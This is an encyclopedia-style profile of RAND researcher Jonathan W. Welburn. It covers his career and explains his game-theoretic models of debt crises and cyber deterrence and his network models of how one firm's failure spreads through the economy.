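# Jonathan W. Welburn: his career at RAND and his research on systemic risk and AI

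## Education, posts at RAND and public roles

Jonathan W. Welburn is a senior researcher at RAND and a professor of policy analysis at its graduate school. He trained as an engineer and economist, and he studies how failures spread through economies. His research first covered debt crises, later cyberattacks and networks of firms, and most recently the adoption of AI. RAND is a nonprofit, nonpartisan organisation that does research for policymakers, according to its profile of its chief executive, *Jason Matheny* (2023). It is based in Santa Monica, California, and its sponsors are government agencies, international organisations and foundations, according to the Association for Psychological Science's employer profile, *RAND Corporation*.

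It makes sense for an engineer to study economic crises, because industrial engineers analyze how a whole system of machines, inventory and people behaves when one part stops. An economy is also such a system, but a more complicated one because its people and firms have expectations about one another.

Welburn's main discipline is operations research, the use of mathematical models to analyse and improve decisions. A classic example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest round trip that visits every major city in a region. Twelve cities allow about 20 million possible round trips, so the salesman needs a way to find a good one without pricing them all. Students at Welburn's university used this problem to explain the field to schoolchildren, according to its industrial engineering department's summer newsletter (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2016).

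His main subject is systemic risk, the risk that one failure will spread through connections and damage a whole system. For example, if the company that handles card payments for a whole street has an outage, every shop there loses sales, including those that were doing well.

### Training at Wisconsin

Welburn has a bachelor's degree in economics and industrial and systems engineering and a doctorate in decision science and operations research, both from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. These details come from the Society for Risk Analysis' *Candidate for Treasurer-Elect* (2021), a statement from his campaign for office in that scholarly society. It lists no separate master's degree.

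Vicki Bier advised him through both degrees. She had spent the first six years after her own doctorate as a consultant to the nuclear industry, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison newsletter (2018). Her research applied decision analysis, risk analysis and game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) to homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). Welburn's later career looks much like an extension of her research. He worked on game theory and cybersecurity, had the Department of Homeland Security as one of his sponsors, and followed Bier onto the councils of two professional societies.

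By the summer of 2016, Welburn had been a graduate student for six years and was working on two subjects, food safety risk and global financial crises. The food safety work involved large, often messy data sets, which made it easy to share with undergraduates. He mentored eight students in those years, usually two at a time. One of them, Steve Hoerning, co-authored a paper from Bier's group and went on to a doctorate in operations research at Stanford. Hoerning said in a University of Wisconsin–Madison department newsletter that he did not think he would have pursued a doctorate without meeting Welburn.

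Welburn wrote his dissertation about the financial crises. He studied contagion, the spread of a failure or loss of confidence from one country, firm or market to another, and focused on contagion through crises of confidence. For example, if lenders doubt that a government will repay its debt, they ask for higher interest, which makes repayment harder and can cause the default they feared. Doubt about one country can then spread to similar countries. Welburn framed the problem using risk analysis, modeled it with game theory and used computational techniques from operations research. He was already publishing on debt crises with Kjell Hausken of the University of Stavanger in Norway. The page *Jonathan William Welburn* on RePEc, an index of economics papers, dates their first joint work to 2014.

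Welburn planned to defend his dissertation in August 2016, according to an announcement, so he probably received his doctorate that year. The dissertation's title and the year of the degree don't appear in the newsletter, his 2021 candidate statement or RAND's biography of him.

Welburn was already combining economics with engineering as a student. He founded a Society of Mathematical Finance, helped to mentor Madison's team in the College National Fed Challenge (a contest in which students analyse the US economy and recommend monetary policy) and taught engineering economic analysis, the largest class in his department. He also won two student awards from the Society for Risk Analysis, one from its specialists in decision analysis in 2014 and one from its specialists in economics in 2015. Bier said in 2016 that Welburn "always wants to try something new".

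### Titles and teaching at RAND

The date of Welburn's move to RAND is uncertain by up to three years. By the summer of 2016 he had accepted a job as a policy analyst, to start after his defence, but the department's newsletter did not name the employer. It was probably RAND, since his candidate statement mentions no post between Wisconsin and RAND. The earliest firm date is 2019, when INFORMS, the professional association for operations research, listed him with a RAND affiliation on the editorial board of its journal *Decision Analysis*.

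He was an operations researcher at that time. A biographical note from NSI in November 2019 gives that title and lists his topics as cyber deterrence, systemic cyber risk and the cybersecurity of industrial supply chains. Defense One's *Author Archive* gives the same title above an article he wrote with Anu Narayanan about DarkSide, the hacking group that shut down a major US fuel pipeline in 2021. By February 2025 he was a senior researcher, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Committee Members and Biographies* (2025), so his title probably changed between 2021 and 2025. He still holds the senior post.

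Biographers' descriptions of Welburn's work changed along with his title. In 2019 they described nearly all of it as cybersecurity research. RAND's current biography first lists his work on economic security and stability under "transformative AI", including studies of AI's effects on the wider economy, labour markets and the financial system. His cyber research appears below that, as part of a broader portfolio.

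Welburn was on the faculty of RAND's graduate school by October 2021. He teaches computational economics there. The field uses computers to solve economic models that are too complex to solve by hand, such as models of many countries or firms that each respond to the rest. In 2021 he was also the digital gaming lead in the school's Tech + Narrative Lab.

The school changed its name during his time there, from the Pardee RAND Graduate School to the RAND School of Public Policy. The change seems to date from the second half of 2025 or later, because in June 2025 EasyChair's *ESREL & SRA-E 2025* (2025), the programme of a European conference on safety and risk, still gave his affiliation under the old name. Conference programmes sometimes carry old affiliations, though, so the change could be slightly earlier.

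### Sponsors and two applied projects

Most of Welburn's named sponsors are parts of the US federal government. RAND lists the Department of Defense, the Air Force, the Army and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. In a 2021 statement, Welburn also named CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, as a sponsor of his research on cyber risk. He led a team for CISA that modelled and ranked systemically important entities, organisations whose failure would do wide damage because others depend on them. He has also briefed officials at the White House and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

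Sponsored research addresses the sponsors' questions, which probably explains some of the variety in Welburn's subjects. Two projects for state and local government were well outside defence and cybersecurity.

In 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Welburn worked with the economist Aaron Strong and other RAND colleagues on a decision tool for state and local policymakers, who had to decide whether to close schools, restaurants and other businesses, and for how long. Closures would slow the disease but also cost people income, and different experts usually estimated these effects with different models. The RAND team used an epidemic model alongside an economic model to estimate both the health effects and the economic cost of each policy. Policymakers still had to make the political decision of how much income to give up for a given reduction in illness.

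In the second project, Welburn led a team that studied for California's state treasurer whether a public banking option could work across the state, according to the Office of Financial Research. RAND appears to describe the same work as policy on "financial inclusion for unbanked Californians", meaning people without bank accounts. Neither biography names the programme, but the description fits CalAccount, California's proposal for a bank account without fees and the subject of a 2024 RAND study.

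Market failure links Welburn's work on banking for poor households to his work on contagion between countries, and it appears beside systemic risk in most descriptions of his research. A market fails in this sense when buyers and sellers each act sensibly but leave a need unmet or impose a cost on somebody else. A bank may lose money on very small accounts and so charge fees that keep poorer customers away. A firm may spend too little on cybersecurity because other firms would bear much of the damage from an attack. In both cases, the policy question is whether a government can do better than the market at an acceptable cost. In his 2021 statement, Welburn mentions another project of this type, on economic policies to address racial disparities.

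### Outside roles

Welburn's longest tie outside RAND is with the Society for Risk Analysis, which dates from 1980 and publishes the journal *Risk Analysis* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2023). He first went to its annual meeting in 2012, as a student, and by 2021 he was co-chair of its specialty group on defence and security. In December 2021 the society announced his election as treasurer-elect, a seat on its governing council (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021). As a candidate, he aimed to support advances in the science, broaden participation in the field and help research reach practice and policy.

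He seems to have left that council since. RAND's biography still lists him as serving on it, but the council list on the Society for Risk Analysis's website in March 2026 does not include him. It names Jun Zhuang as treasurer and Joost Santos as treasurer-elect. The society's own list is better evidence, so the biography is probably out of date.

The Decision Analysis Society is a section of INFORMS for people who study how to make choices under uncertainty. Both RAND and the Office of Financial Research describe Welburn as a member of its council. Such biographies often share a single source, usually the person concerned, so the second adds little evidence. His work for INFORMS is easier to confirm because INFORMS still listed him on the editorial board of *Decision Analysis* in 2025, six years after the earlier listing.

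Welburn is also involved with the US Cybersecurity Group of the Aspen Institute, a policy forum. The group's co-chair, Kemba Walden, told a House of Representatives committee in January 2025 that it had published cybersecurity recommendations for the new administration, based on its members' experience. *Written Testimony of Kemba Walden* (2025) includes some of them. Aspen Digital's *Jonathan W. Welburn* says he researches systemic cyber risks and ways that markets could improve cybersecurity. He also briefed journalists on ransomware and retaliation for the National Press Foundation in September 2021.

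The second is the Financial Research Advisory Committee, a non-regulatory body of the Office of Financial Research, which is part of the US Treasury. Congress created the office in 2010, after the financial crisis, in the Dodd-Frank Act. *UCSB Statistics and Applied Probability Scholar Named to Treasury Department Advisory Committee* (Estrada, 2012), written when the committee was new, describes the office's job as improving the quality and accessibility of financial data and serving the council of regulators that monitors financial stability. The committee advises the office on what to research, what data to collect and which methods to use, according to the office's *Financial Research Advisory Committee*.

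Welburn's background is unusual on the committee. The chairman in February 2025 was Randall Kroszner, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, and most of the other members had made their careers in central banks, investment firms, financial regulation or academic finance. Of the thirteen members' biographies, only Welburn's mentions cyber threats. Cybersecurity was on the committee's agenda as early as 2017 and again in October 2024, when members also discussed AI. It is unclear whether Welburn had joined by then, because the earliest dated list that includes him is from February 2025.

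## Game models of debt crises and cyberattacks

Welburn applied game theory first to debt crises and later to cyberattacks. A game-theoretic model has players, the choices each player can make, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

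A game can have several equilibria. Suppose two savers keep money in a bank that has lent half of it out. If both leave their money in, both get it back later with interest. If only one withdraws early, that saver gets the money back without interest and the other gets nothing. If both withdraw early, each gets half. Each saver should therefore do whatever they expect the other to do. Both waiting and both withdrawing are equilibria, so a sound bank can fail just because its savers expect it to.

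### Debt crises

Welburn wrote most of his papers on debt crises with Kjell Hausken. In 2002, Hausken and Thomas Plümper had already published a game model of how the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and joint action by governments could contain a spreading crisis.

In *A game theoretic model of economic crises* (2015), Welburn and Hausken modelled the world economy as a game between countries, central banks, banks, firms and households. *A Game-Theoretic Model with Empirics of Economic Crises*, a working paper from November of that year, added intergovernmental lenders and applied the model to Greece and Germany. It was probably an early version of their 2017 journal article on the eurozone, *Game theoretic modeling of economic systems and the European debt crisis*.

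A country in the working paper's model chooses how much to borrow, tax, spend and invest, and whether to default. A lender first sets an interest rate, and the country then decides how much to borrow. A government may default even when it can afford to pay, because foreign lenders can't easily seize its property the way a bank can repossess a house. It keeps paying only because default carries a penalty, which Welburn and Hausken model as a loss of part of the country's welfare. A borrower defaults when the interest it owes exceeds this penalty.

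Under this rule, lenders' beliefs can cause a default. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government owes €100 billion and a default would cost it the equivalent of €8 billion. It pays if the interest rate is 5%, because it owes only €5 billion in interest, but defaults at 10%, when it owes €10 billion. Lenders in the model can add the expected loss from default to the rate they charge. They charge 5% if they trust the government, which then pays them, but if they fear a default, they charge 10% and the higher interest causes the government to default.

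To avoid such a spiral, Welburn and Hausken advise central banks to cut rates faster than usual after a shock if many borrowers are close to defaulting. Welburn later wrote *Crises Beyond Belief*, a solo article on beliefs in the eurozone crisis. RePEc's entry for *Game-Theoretic Perspectives on Financial Crises* lists the article's date as August 2020.

Welburn and Hausken distinguish contagion from crises that only seem to spread. A default can spread through credit, because the lending country loses income it was counting on. A crisis can also spread through trade, because a country in recession buys less from its neighbours. But if the same rise in interest rates hits two countries, both can suffer without any contagion between them. All of these crises can happen in the model even though every player behaves rationally.

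The Greek case suggests that credit mattered more than trade for Germany. When Welburn and Hausken cut Greek productivity by 30% in their model, German welfare hardly changed. Germany's economy was about ten times larger, and only 1% of its exports went to Greece.

In a two-year game using data for 2007 and 2008, Germany represents all of Greece's lenders and first sets an interest rate. Greece, which starts with about €264 billion of debt, then decides how much to borrow and whether to default. If the default penalty is low, Greece borrows €300 billion in 2007 and defaults in 2008, whatever rate Germany sets. If the penalty is a hundred times larger, Germany charges 10.2% and Greece repays. Default is tempting because it lets the Greek government spend €321 billion on public consumption in 2008, compared with only €51 billion if it doesn't default.

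Welburn and Hausken concluded that Germany could not have prevented a default by adjusting interest rates. It would have had to forgive some of the debt or make default more painful. They thought Europe had mostly made default more painful, for example by threatening to force Greece out of the European Union. The EU and IMF also approved €110 billion in loans to Greece in May 2010 in return for spending cuts, and a further €130 billion package had followed by March 2012, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Chronic Sovereign Debt Crises in the Eurozone, 2010–2012*.

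Governments may borrow more if they expect a rescue, a drawback that a two-year game can easily leave out. In *Avoiding Sovereign Default Contagion*, De Ferra and Mallucci modelled bailouts between indebted eurozone countries and found that anticipated bailouts reduce welfare.

The Greek results are a rough guide at best. A version covering 2005 to 2011 closely matched Greece's actual GDP, borrowing and household consumption, but it put average public investment at €2.8 billion a year, when the real figure was €36.2 billion. The default result also depends heavily on the penalty, for which Welburn and Hausken chose two values to compare. They called the game "strictly normative", meaning it shows what a rational government should do and doesn't fully explain what Greece did.

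Hausken and Welburn (2024), in *Debt Crises Between a Country and an International Lender as a Two-Period Game*, model a country that chooses in each period whether to repay, borrow on the markets, ask an international lender for a loan, or default. The lender can approve or refuse the loan. It values growth in the country's consumption, so it resembles the IMF more than a commercial bank.

### Cyber deterrence

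Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it. A potential attacker weighs the gain from attacking against the penalty, much as a potential defaulter does in the debt models.

Traditional deterrence requires that the attacker know the defender can retaliate, and that the defender know who attacked. Cyberattacks undermine both conditions. A state can display its missiles, but demonstrating a cyber weapon usually ruins it, because the weapon relies on a software flaw that the enemy can then fix. Attribution, or working out who carried out a cyberattack, is unreliable because attackers can hide their identity.

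Welburn and two RAND colleagues, Justin Grana and Karen Schwindt, studied whether a defender in this position can still gain from signalling. Signalling means acting or speaking so as to change what an opponent believes about one's abilities or intentions. Their journal article is *Cyber deterrence with imperfect attribution and unverifiable signaling* (2023). The details below come from an earlier version, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt's *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019). "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. The game has five steps:

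1. Chance makes the defender strong or weak at retaliating, and only the defender learns which.
2. The defender claims to be strong or weak, truthfully or not.
3. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack.
4. The defender gets an imperfect warning, which may miss a real attack or be a false alarm.
5. The defender decides whether to retaliate.

The attacker gains 1 from an attack, and the defender loses 1. Retaliation hurts the attacker, especially if the defender is strong, and lets the defender recover part of its loss. If the defender retaliates when there was no attack, both sides lose.

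A simpler example, not from the paper, shows why signals matter. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and punishment would cost it 30. The attacker is then deterred only if the chance of punishment is above one third. A strong defender punishes with probability 0.4 and a weak one with probability 0.1. If the attacker knew which it faced, it would leave the strong defender alone, because the expected punishment (0.4 × 30 = 12) is more than the attack is worth, and it would attack the weak one (0.1 × 30 = 3). But if both send the same signal and each type is equally likely, the attacker expects a punishment of 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, so it attacks either type.

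The strong defender in this example would like to prove its strength, but a weak defender would also claim to be strong. If weak defenders made that claim only a quarter of the time, the chance of punishment after it would be 0.34, just enough to deter an attack. But a weak defender has no reason to be honest even part of the time.

Welburn and colleagues proved that their fuller game has no equilibrium in which the defender always tells the truth. It always has "babbling" equilibria, in which the signals carry no information and the attacker ignores them. Under some conditions it also has an equilibrium with partly honest signals, in which a strong defender always claims strength and a weak one sometimes bluffs. These conditions include fairly good attribution, a defender who is not too likely to be strong, and a weak defender whose punishment is fairly mild.

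In one numerical case, signalling of this kind lowers the chance of an attack to 71.5%, from 77.2% in one of the babbling equilibria. The defender's average payoff rises from −0.36 to −0.298. The paper's formulas imply that a weak defender bluffs about 44% of the time in this case.

The formulas also imply, oddly, that the attacker attacks about 87% of the time after a claim of strength but only 41% of the time after an admission of weakness. A defender who has claimed strength retaliates whatever its warning system shows, so the attacker can expect a loss of 2.6 whether it attacks or not and gains nothing by holding back. A defender who has admitted weakness retaliates only after a warning, and not every time, which gives the attacker more reason for restraint. A weak defender can therefore have a good reason to admit its weakness, because it then faces fewer attacks.

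In the most surprising result, which Welburn and colleagues call "anti-deterrence", signalling makes an attack more likely but leaves the defender slightly better off. In a second numerical case, it raises the chance of an attack from 26.0% to 72.9% and improves the defender's payoff from −0.260 to −0.249. The defender benefits because, when attacks are common, it less often punishes a player who did not attack. The extra attacks also come mostly when the defender is strong and gains the most from retaliating. The researchers therefore asked whether deterrence should always be the goal.

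I would be wary of taking that as policy advice.

The gain is tiny, and it depends on which equilibrium the two sides would otherwise have reached, which the paper does not settle. The same numbers also allow an equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks and the defender always retaliates. Under the paper's payoffs, the defender does better there than with signalling in both numerical cases (−0.25 in the deterrence case and −0.236 in the anti-deterrence case). Constant attack looks attractive to the defender only because the model assumes that retaliation lets a strong defender recover 90% of its loss and a weak one 65% to 70%.

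Signals can reduce attacks somewhat, but complete deterrence is unlikely when attribution is imperfect. The Stimson Center (2025) also recommends better signalling by states, and sees cyber deterrence as mainly a question of political resolve. The model gives a reason to doubt that clearer statements alone will help, because an opponent has no reason to fully believe a threat that a state can make without giving anything up.

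Better attribution may not be enough either. Welburn's model has one attacker, but the model in Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) has several. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because the defender is more likely to blame somebody else for their attacks. In their model, better attribution can even weaken deterrence, for example if the defender gets better at detecting attacks but not at identifying who is responsible.

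### Stockpiling cyber weapons

Welburn and Hausken also studied a state's choice between using a cyber weapon and saving it. The weapons are zero-day exploits, which use software flaws the victim doesn't yet know about. An exploit loses most of its value once the victim discovers it and fixes the flaw. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility that came to light in 2010, used four zero-day exploits.

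In Hausken and Welburn's article on zero-day exploits (2020, in a 2021 journal issue), two players each divide a budget between defending themselves and developing exploits. Each player then chooses how many exploits to use now and how many to stockpile. If defence or development becomes more expensive for one player, the other benefits. Hausken, Welburn and Guizhou Wang extended the model to two periods, so that players could save exploits from the first period for the second.

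### Objections and a public example

A standard objection to these models is that nobody can measure the payoffs, such as the value of an attack to a foreign intelligence agency or the harm a mistaken retaliation would do. Real attackers may also act from anger, habit or bad information instead of choosing the best option.

Welburn and colleagues answer part of this objection by saying that they chose specific numbers only to illustrate their results, which hold over a range of values. Their one-page summary of the model, *Insight on the Strategy of Cyber Deterrence Through Game Theory* (2019), presents it as a framework to which others can add further features of cyber conflict. Their reply is a good defence of the claim that signalling can help, but a weaker one of any claim about how much it would help a particular country, because that depends on the numbers.

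The objection that players may be irrational is harder to answer. Welburn and Hausken themselves suggested a lack of rationality or planning in Greece as one possible reason their model got public investment so wrong.

The deterrence paper also lists options that its model leaves out. The defender can't invest in better attribution or stronger retaliation, and it can't make a threat more believable by using up a weapon as a demonstration. Welburn has since co-written two broader reviews, one on attacker-defender games and cybersecurity (2024) and one on game theory and risk analysis in infrastructure and networks (2025).

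Welburn wrote about signalling and attribution for a general audience in "Is DarkSide Really Sorry? Is It Even DarkSide?", a 2021 commentary in Defense One on the DarkSide pipeline attack and the hackers' subsequent apology. In game theory, such an apology is cheap talk, since a group that feared retaliation would have reason to apologise whether or not it was sorry. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm who had written it.

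## Network models of how one firm's failure spreads

In Welburn's network models, each firm buys from some firms and sells to others, and losses spread through those purchases. The models have many firms, none of which plans ahead, whereas the games in his work on debt and deterrence have a handful of players who try to anticipate each other.

His main collaborator on this work is Aaron Strong, the economist from the COVID-19 project, who has also taught at RAND's graduate school. From 2018 to 2023 they co-wrote at least ten pieces, most of them with other RAND colleagues. These include an estimate of the global cost of cyberattacks, a ranking of US firms by how much damage their troubles could cause, a journal article on cyberattacks that spread, and a mathematical paper on how far missing data can distort such rankings. They also worked on several reports about critical infrastructure for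 the Department of Homeland Security.

### Input-output models

An input-output model is a table of what each firm or industry buys from the others, which economists use to trace how a shock travels. Wassily Leontief pioneered the method. Its central equation is

x = (I − A)⁻¹f

- x is the list of every firm's total output.
- f is the list of what each firm sells to final buyers, such as households.
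- A is the table of inputs. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount firm j buys from firm i for each dollar of firm j's output.
- I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1.
- The exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix version of dividing. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse.

The inverse adds up what consumers buy, the inputs needed to make those goods, the inputs for those inputs, and so on.

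In an invented example, firm 1 sells 100 to consumers and buys 20 from firm 2, which buys 10 from firm 3. Firm 1 therefore needs 0.2 of firm 2's product per unit of output, and firm 2 needs 0.5 of firm 3's. With final sales of 100 for firm 1 and none for the others, the equation gives outputs of 100, 20 and 10.

Now suppose a cyberattack halves firm 3's output. If every firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels, firm 2 can make only half as much, and so can firm 1. Consumers lose 50, which is five times firm 3's total sales. But if firm 2 can buy half of the missing input elsewhere, it can still make 75% as much as before, and consumers lose only 25. A firm's position in the network can therefore matter more than its size, but how much it matters depends on how easily its customers can replace what it supplies.

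Leontief's equation doesn't give this answer by itself, because it traces losses from buyers back to suppliers. If consumers halved their purchases from firm 1, the equation would correctly show firm 2 losing 10 and firm 3 losing 5. A failed supplier causes losses in the other direction. *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions* (Prier, Strong and Welburn, 2023) therefore uses a variant called the Ghosh model, which follows each firm's sales forward to its customers. In its simplest form, the Ghosh model passes on only the dollar value of the missing goods, so firm 3's lost 5 would cost consumers just 5. The choice of model can thus change the estimated damage tenfold.

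### The global cost of cyberattacks

Strong and Welburn first applied input-output tables to cyber risk in a 2018 RAND study with lead author Paul Dreyer and four other colleagues. Dreyer's *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator* (2018) describes the method in three steps. The user estimates the value at risk in each industry and country, then the direct cost of attacks, and then the cost that spreads between industries. The last step uses OECD data on more than 60 countries.

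The study put direct costs at $275 billion to $6.6 trillion and total costs at $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. At both ends of the range, about two thirds of the total comes from costs spreading from one industry to another. Schneier, in *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity*, called it the best work he had seen on the question but noted that the results were "all over the map". The highest total is 28 times the lowest, so the study is more useful for testing assumptions than as an estimate.

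Later estimates fall near the low end of RAND's range. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It relies heavily on surveys of victims and avoids large economic models. The UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) puts the cost to Britain alone at £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. These figures don't measure quite the same thing as RAND's totals, but RAND's highest estimate of direct costs alone is more than six times the top of GovAI's interval.

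A low yearly average doesn't rule out a rare disaster, though. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), the technical report behind GovAI's estimate, treats cybercrime as harm that builds up over many scattered incidents. Welburn and Strong's later work is instead about how trouble at one company reaches the whole economy.

### From industries to single firms

Such a company can be hard to see in industry tables. When one of a hundred bakeries closes, the figures for baking barely change, even if that bakery supplied every hospital in the city.

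Welburn, Strong and six colleagues therefore modelled individual firms in RAND's *Systemic Risk in the Broad Economy*, a report from January 2020. Welburn described the method in a talk that December, and he and Strong gave more detail on the data in a Wall Street Journal commentary, RAND's *Too Interconnected to Fail* (2020). It has five steps:

1. They collected the annual 10-K filings of all US public companies, which must name any customer or supplier that represents more than 10% of revenue.
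2. They used statistical inference to estimate the links that the filings leave out, and fitted the likely links to financial data.
3. They applied a shock to one firm, equal to 1% of its revenue.
4. They traced the loss up to the firm's suppliers and their suppliers, and down to its customers and their customers.
5. They repeated this for the top 1,000 firms and ranked them by the loss to GDP.

In the December talk *Systemic cyber risks*, Welburn (2020) ranked Amazon first, with Apple, Comcast and AT&T close behind. His chart of the top twenty seems to show a slightly different order, with Comcast second, then UnitedHealth, Walmart and Prudential, and Apple seventh. Welburn emphasised technology and telecoms, but five of the twenty are health insurers, pharmacy chains or drug distributors. Only two, Bank of America and Citigroup, are banks, which supports his main point that regulators who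 watch only the financial sector will miss much of the risk.

The ranking favours large firms, because 1% of Amazon's revenue is a much bigger shock than 1% of a small firm's. Loss per dollar of revenue is a better measure of a firm's position in the network. The Japan Times (2020) reported that only two of the firms with the highest losses on this measure were financial institutions. It gave the example of GoDaddy, which registers domain names. A 1% shock would cost GoDaddy $200,000 and the wider economy over $4 million, because customers could lose their internet presence. Both amounts look too small for a company with billions in annual revenue, so the twenty-to-one ratio is probably more informative than the dollar figures.

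Welburn and Strong called such firms "too interconnected to fail". They compared Amazon's cloud business to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Pooling many mortgages protected investors against a few defaults but exposed them all to a general fall in the market. Similarly, a company that moves to Amazon's cloud is safer from a fire in one data centre, but an attack on the cloud itself could stop thousands of companies at once. This happened on a smaller scale in 2016, when an attack on Dyn, which helped direct internet traffic to websites, took Netflix, PayPal and the BBC offline for several hours.

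In *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, Welburn and Strong (2021) use the term cascading failure for cases like the Dyn attack, in which one firm's trouble spreads to the firms that depend on it. They distinguish this from common-cause failure, in which one weakness hits many firms directly. Welburn's example is WannaCry, malware that struck hospitals, transport and telecoms companies in 2017. Several firms can also fail at the same time by coincidence, which Welburn and Strong call independent failure.

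Welburn and Strong modeled only cascading failures quantitatively. They adapted industry-level tables to estimate the total loss from an incident at a single firm, and compared the results with a case with known damages. That is a useful check, but one case isn't enough to show that the model works for other kinds of firm or attack.

Welburn, Strong and colleagues extended the firm-level approach to other countries in *The Global Economy at the Firm-Level* (2023). They again found that trouble at a single firm can noticeably affect total output, and that the riskiest firms come from many sectors. The amount of hidden risk differed between countries.

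### Systemically important entities

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has been trying to identify such firms since at least 2021. It planned to choose systemically important entities by their "economic centrality, network centrality and logical dominance", according to Executive Gov (2021). RAND's firm rankings come close to measuring economic and network centrality.

CISA also has a list of 55 national critical functions, such as distributing electricity and processing payments, whose loss would badly damage the country. The entities are the organisations responsible for the systems that support those functions, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Building Resilience and Reducing Systemic Risk to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). A network model can show CISA which functions support the others and which firms support the functions.

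Prier and colleagues matched most of the functions to industries and estimated how much activity each supports. Moving materials by pipeline ranked first, with every $1 of output generating about $1.80 across the functions. Capital markets, radio and television broadcasting, and education came next. The ranking is hard to accept as a measure of importance because it puts electricity distribution in the lower half, and hardly any of the other functions would last long without power.

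This is because the model measures impact in dollars, and electricity is cheap compared with the value of what people do with it. Prier and colleagues warned that their multipliers don't rank the functions by importance to society. A function's total economic impact also depends on its size, so a large function with a low multiplier can have a greater impact than a small one with a high multiplier.

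Software dependence is even harder to model from payments. In *Identifying Critical IT Products and Services* (2022), a study for Homeland Security, Romanosky, Bordeaux and colleagues, including Welburn and Strong, found that modern commercial applications rely on hundreds of small free and open-source software libraries. Companies pay nothing for these libraries, so the dependence never appears in an input-output table. The researchers therefore mapped the libraries separately and used the earlier work on interconnected firms for only one part of the study. They also found that smaller but better-connected firms can create disproportionate risk.

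*Identifying and prioritizing systemically important entities* (Bordeaux, Welburn and colleagues, 2023) brought much of this work together for CISA. According to RAND, the report covers risks in software supply chains, RAND's past support for the agency and the limits of the analysis.

CISA's progress was slow. It set up an office to work with the chosen organisations and set an end-of-September target for identifying the first of them, according to Federal News Network's *CISA establishing ‘systemically important entities’ office*. In November 2024 it was still identifying them, as Smith (2024) reported in *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities*. Better models would not have removed one obstacle, which is that CISA needs an act of Congress to attach any benefits or duties to the label, according to PubKGroup's *CISA working on identifying critical infrastructure in advance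 of legislation*.

### Missing links

The 10% disclosure rule leaves out most supplier links, probably including the ones that worry Welburn most. Amazon's cloud business has millions of customers, few of which could account for 10% of Amazon's revenue. Many of them also spend far less than 10% of their budgets on its services. Much of the case for Amazon's central position must therefore depend on inferred links.

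Strong and Welburn examined the problem with three mathematically minded co-authors. Geneson, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating systemic importance with missing data in input-output graphs*, asked how wrong a ranking can be when part of the network is invisible. They score each firm's importance with the formula

v = (α/N)(I − (1 − α)W′)⁻¹**1**

Here v is the list of scores, N is the number of firms and α is labour's share in production. W lists the share of each firm's inputs that comes from each supplier, W′ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and **1** is a column of ones.

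The formula is the same as PageRank, which Google used to rank websites. A firm's score is the share of time an imaginary visitor spends there. At each step, the visitor moves from a firm to one of its suppliers or, with probability α, jumps to a random firm instead. In the paper's example, two firms supply each other and four smaller customers. If α is 0.5, each supplier scores 1/3 and each customer scores 1/12.

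If no firm is missing more than a share δ of its inputs, the errors in all the scores add up to at most

δ(1 − α)(2 − δ) / (α(1 − δ))

For example, if α is 0.5 and a tenth of each firm's inputs is missing, the errors in the firms' scores add up to at most 0.21, while the scores themselves add up to 1. A ranking based on such data would be rough but usable. If half of each firm's inputs are missing, the limit rises to 1.5, which guarantees almost nothing about the scores' accuracy.

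The reassuring result holds only if the missing data are spread thinly across firms. If some firms' data are missing entirely, the worst-case error stays large no matter how few those firms are. This is a serious problem for the 2020 ranking, because the disclosure rule applies only to public companies. Mapping only the part of the network around one firm can also give badly wrong scores, except in certain chain-like networks where distant firms have little influence.

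These are worst cases, and real gaps may do less harm, but Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2026) also found distortions in real data. An earlier version, titled *Firm level production networks*, compared tax records from Ecuador and Hungary, which have no reporting threshold, with data from FactSet, a leading commercial database. The two countries' networks were very similar, but several important properties were biased in data with missing links. Statistical methods can fill gaps, but they need to be trained on complete networks like these.

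### Substitution and recovery time

Geneson and colleagues used a Cobb-Douglas model, in which firms can partly replace one input with another and always spend the same share of their sales on each. In the three-firm illustration, consumers would lose about 7 with this model if firm 3's output were halved, compared with 50 under fixed proportions.

Under this Cobb-Douglas assumption, a firm's importance score equals its share of sales, so a regulator looking for firms that are too interconnected to fail could just list the largest sellers. A firm's position in the network matters separately from its sales only if important inputs are hard to replace. Dew-Becker, in *Tail Risk in Production Networks*, found that this difficulty matters most for large shocks, when an industry's true importance can differ greatly from its share of sales. The 1% shock in the 2020 study may therefore be too small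 to reveal the firms whose complete failure would do the most damage.

Welburn and his co-authors accept much of this criticism. Geneson and colleagues proposed, as the next step, a model with a separate setting for how easily each industry can switch inputs. Prier and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out switching from rail to road, or from wired to wireless networks. They advised keeping such alternatives independent so that one failure can't remove both.

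The right assumption depends partly on how long an outage lasts. Fixed proportions may be realistic at first, because a shop can't change its payment company in an hour, but it probably can after a month. Stocks of spare parts, by contrast, protect a factory only for the first few days, until they run out.

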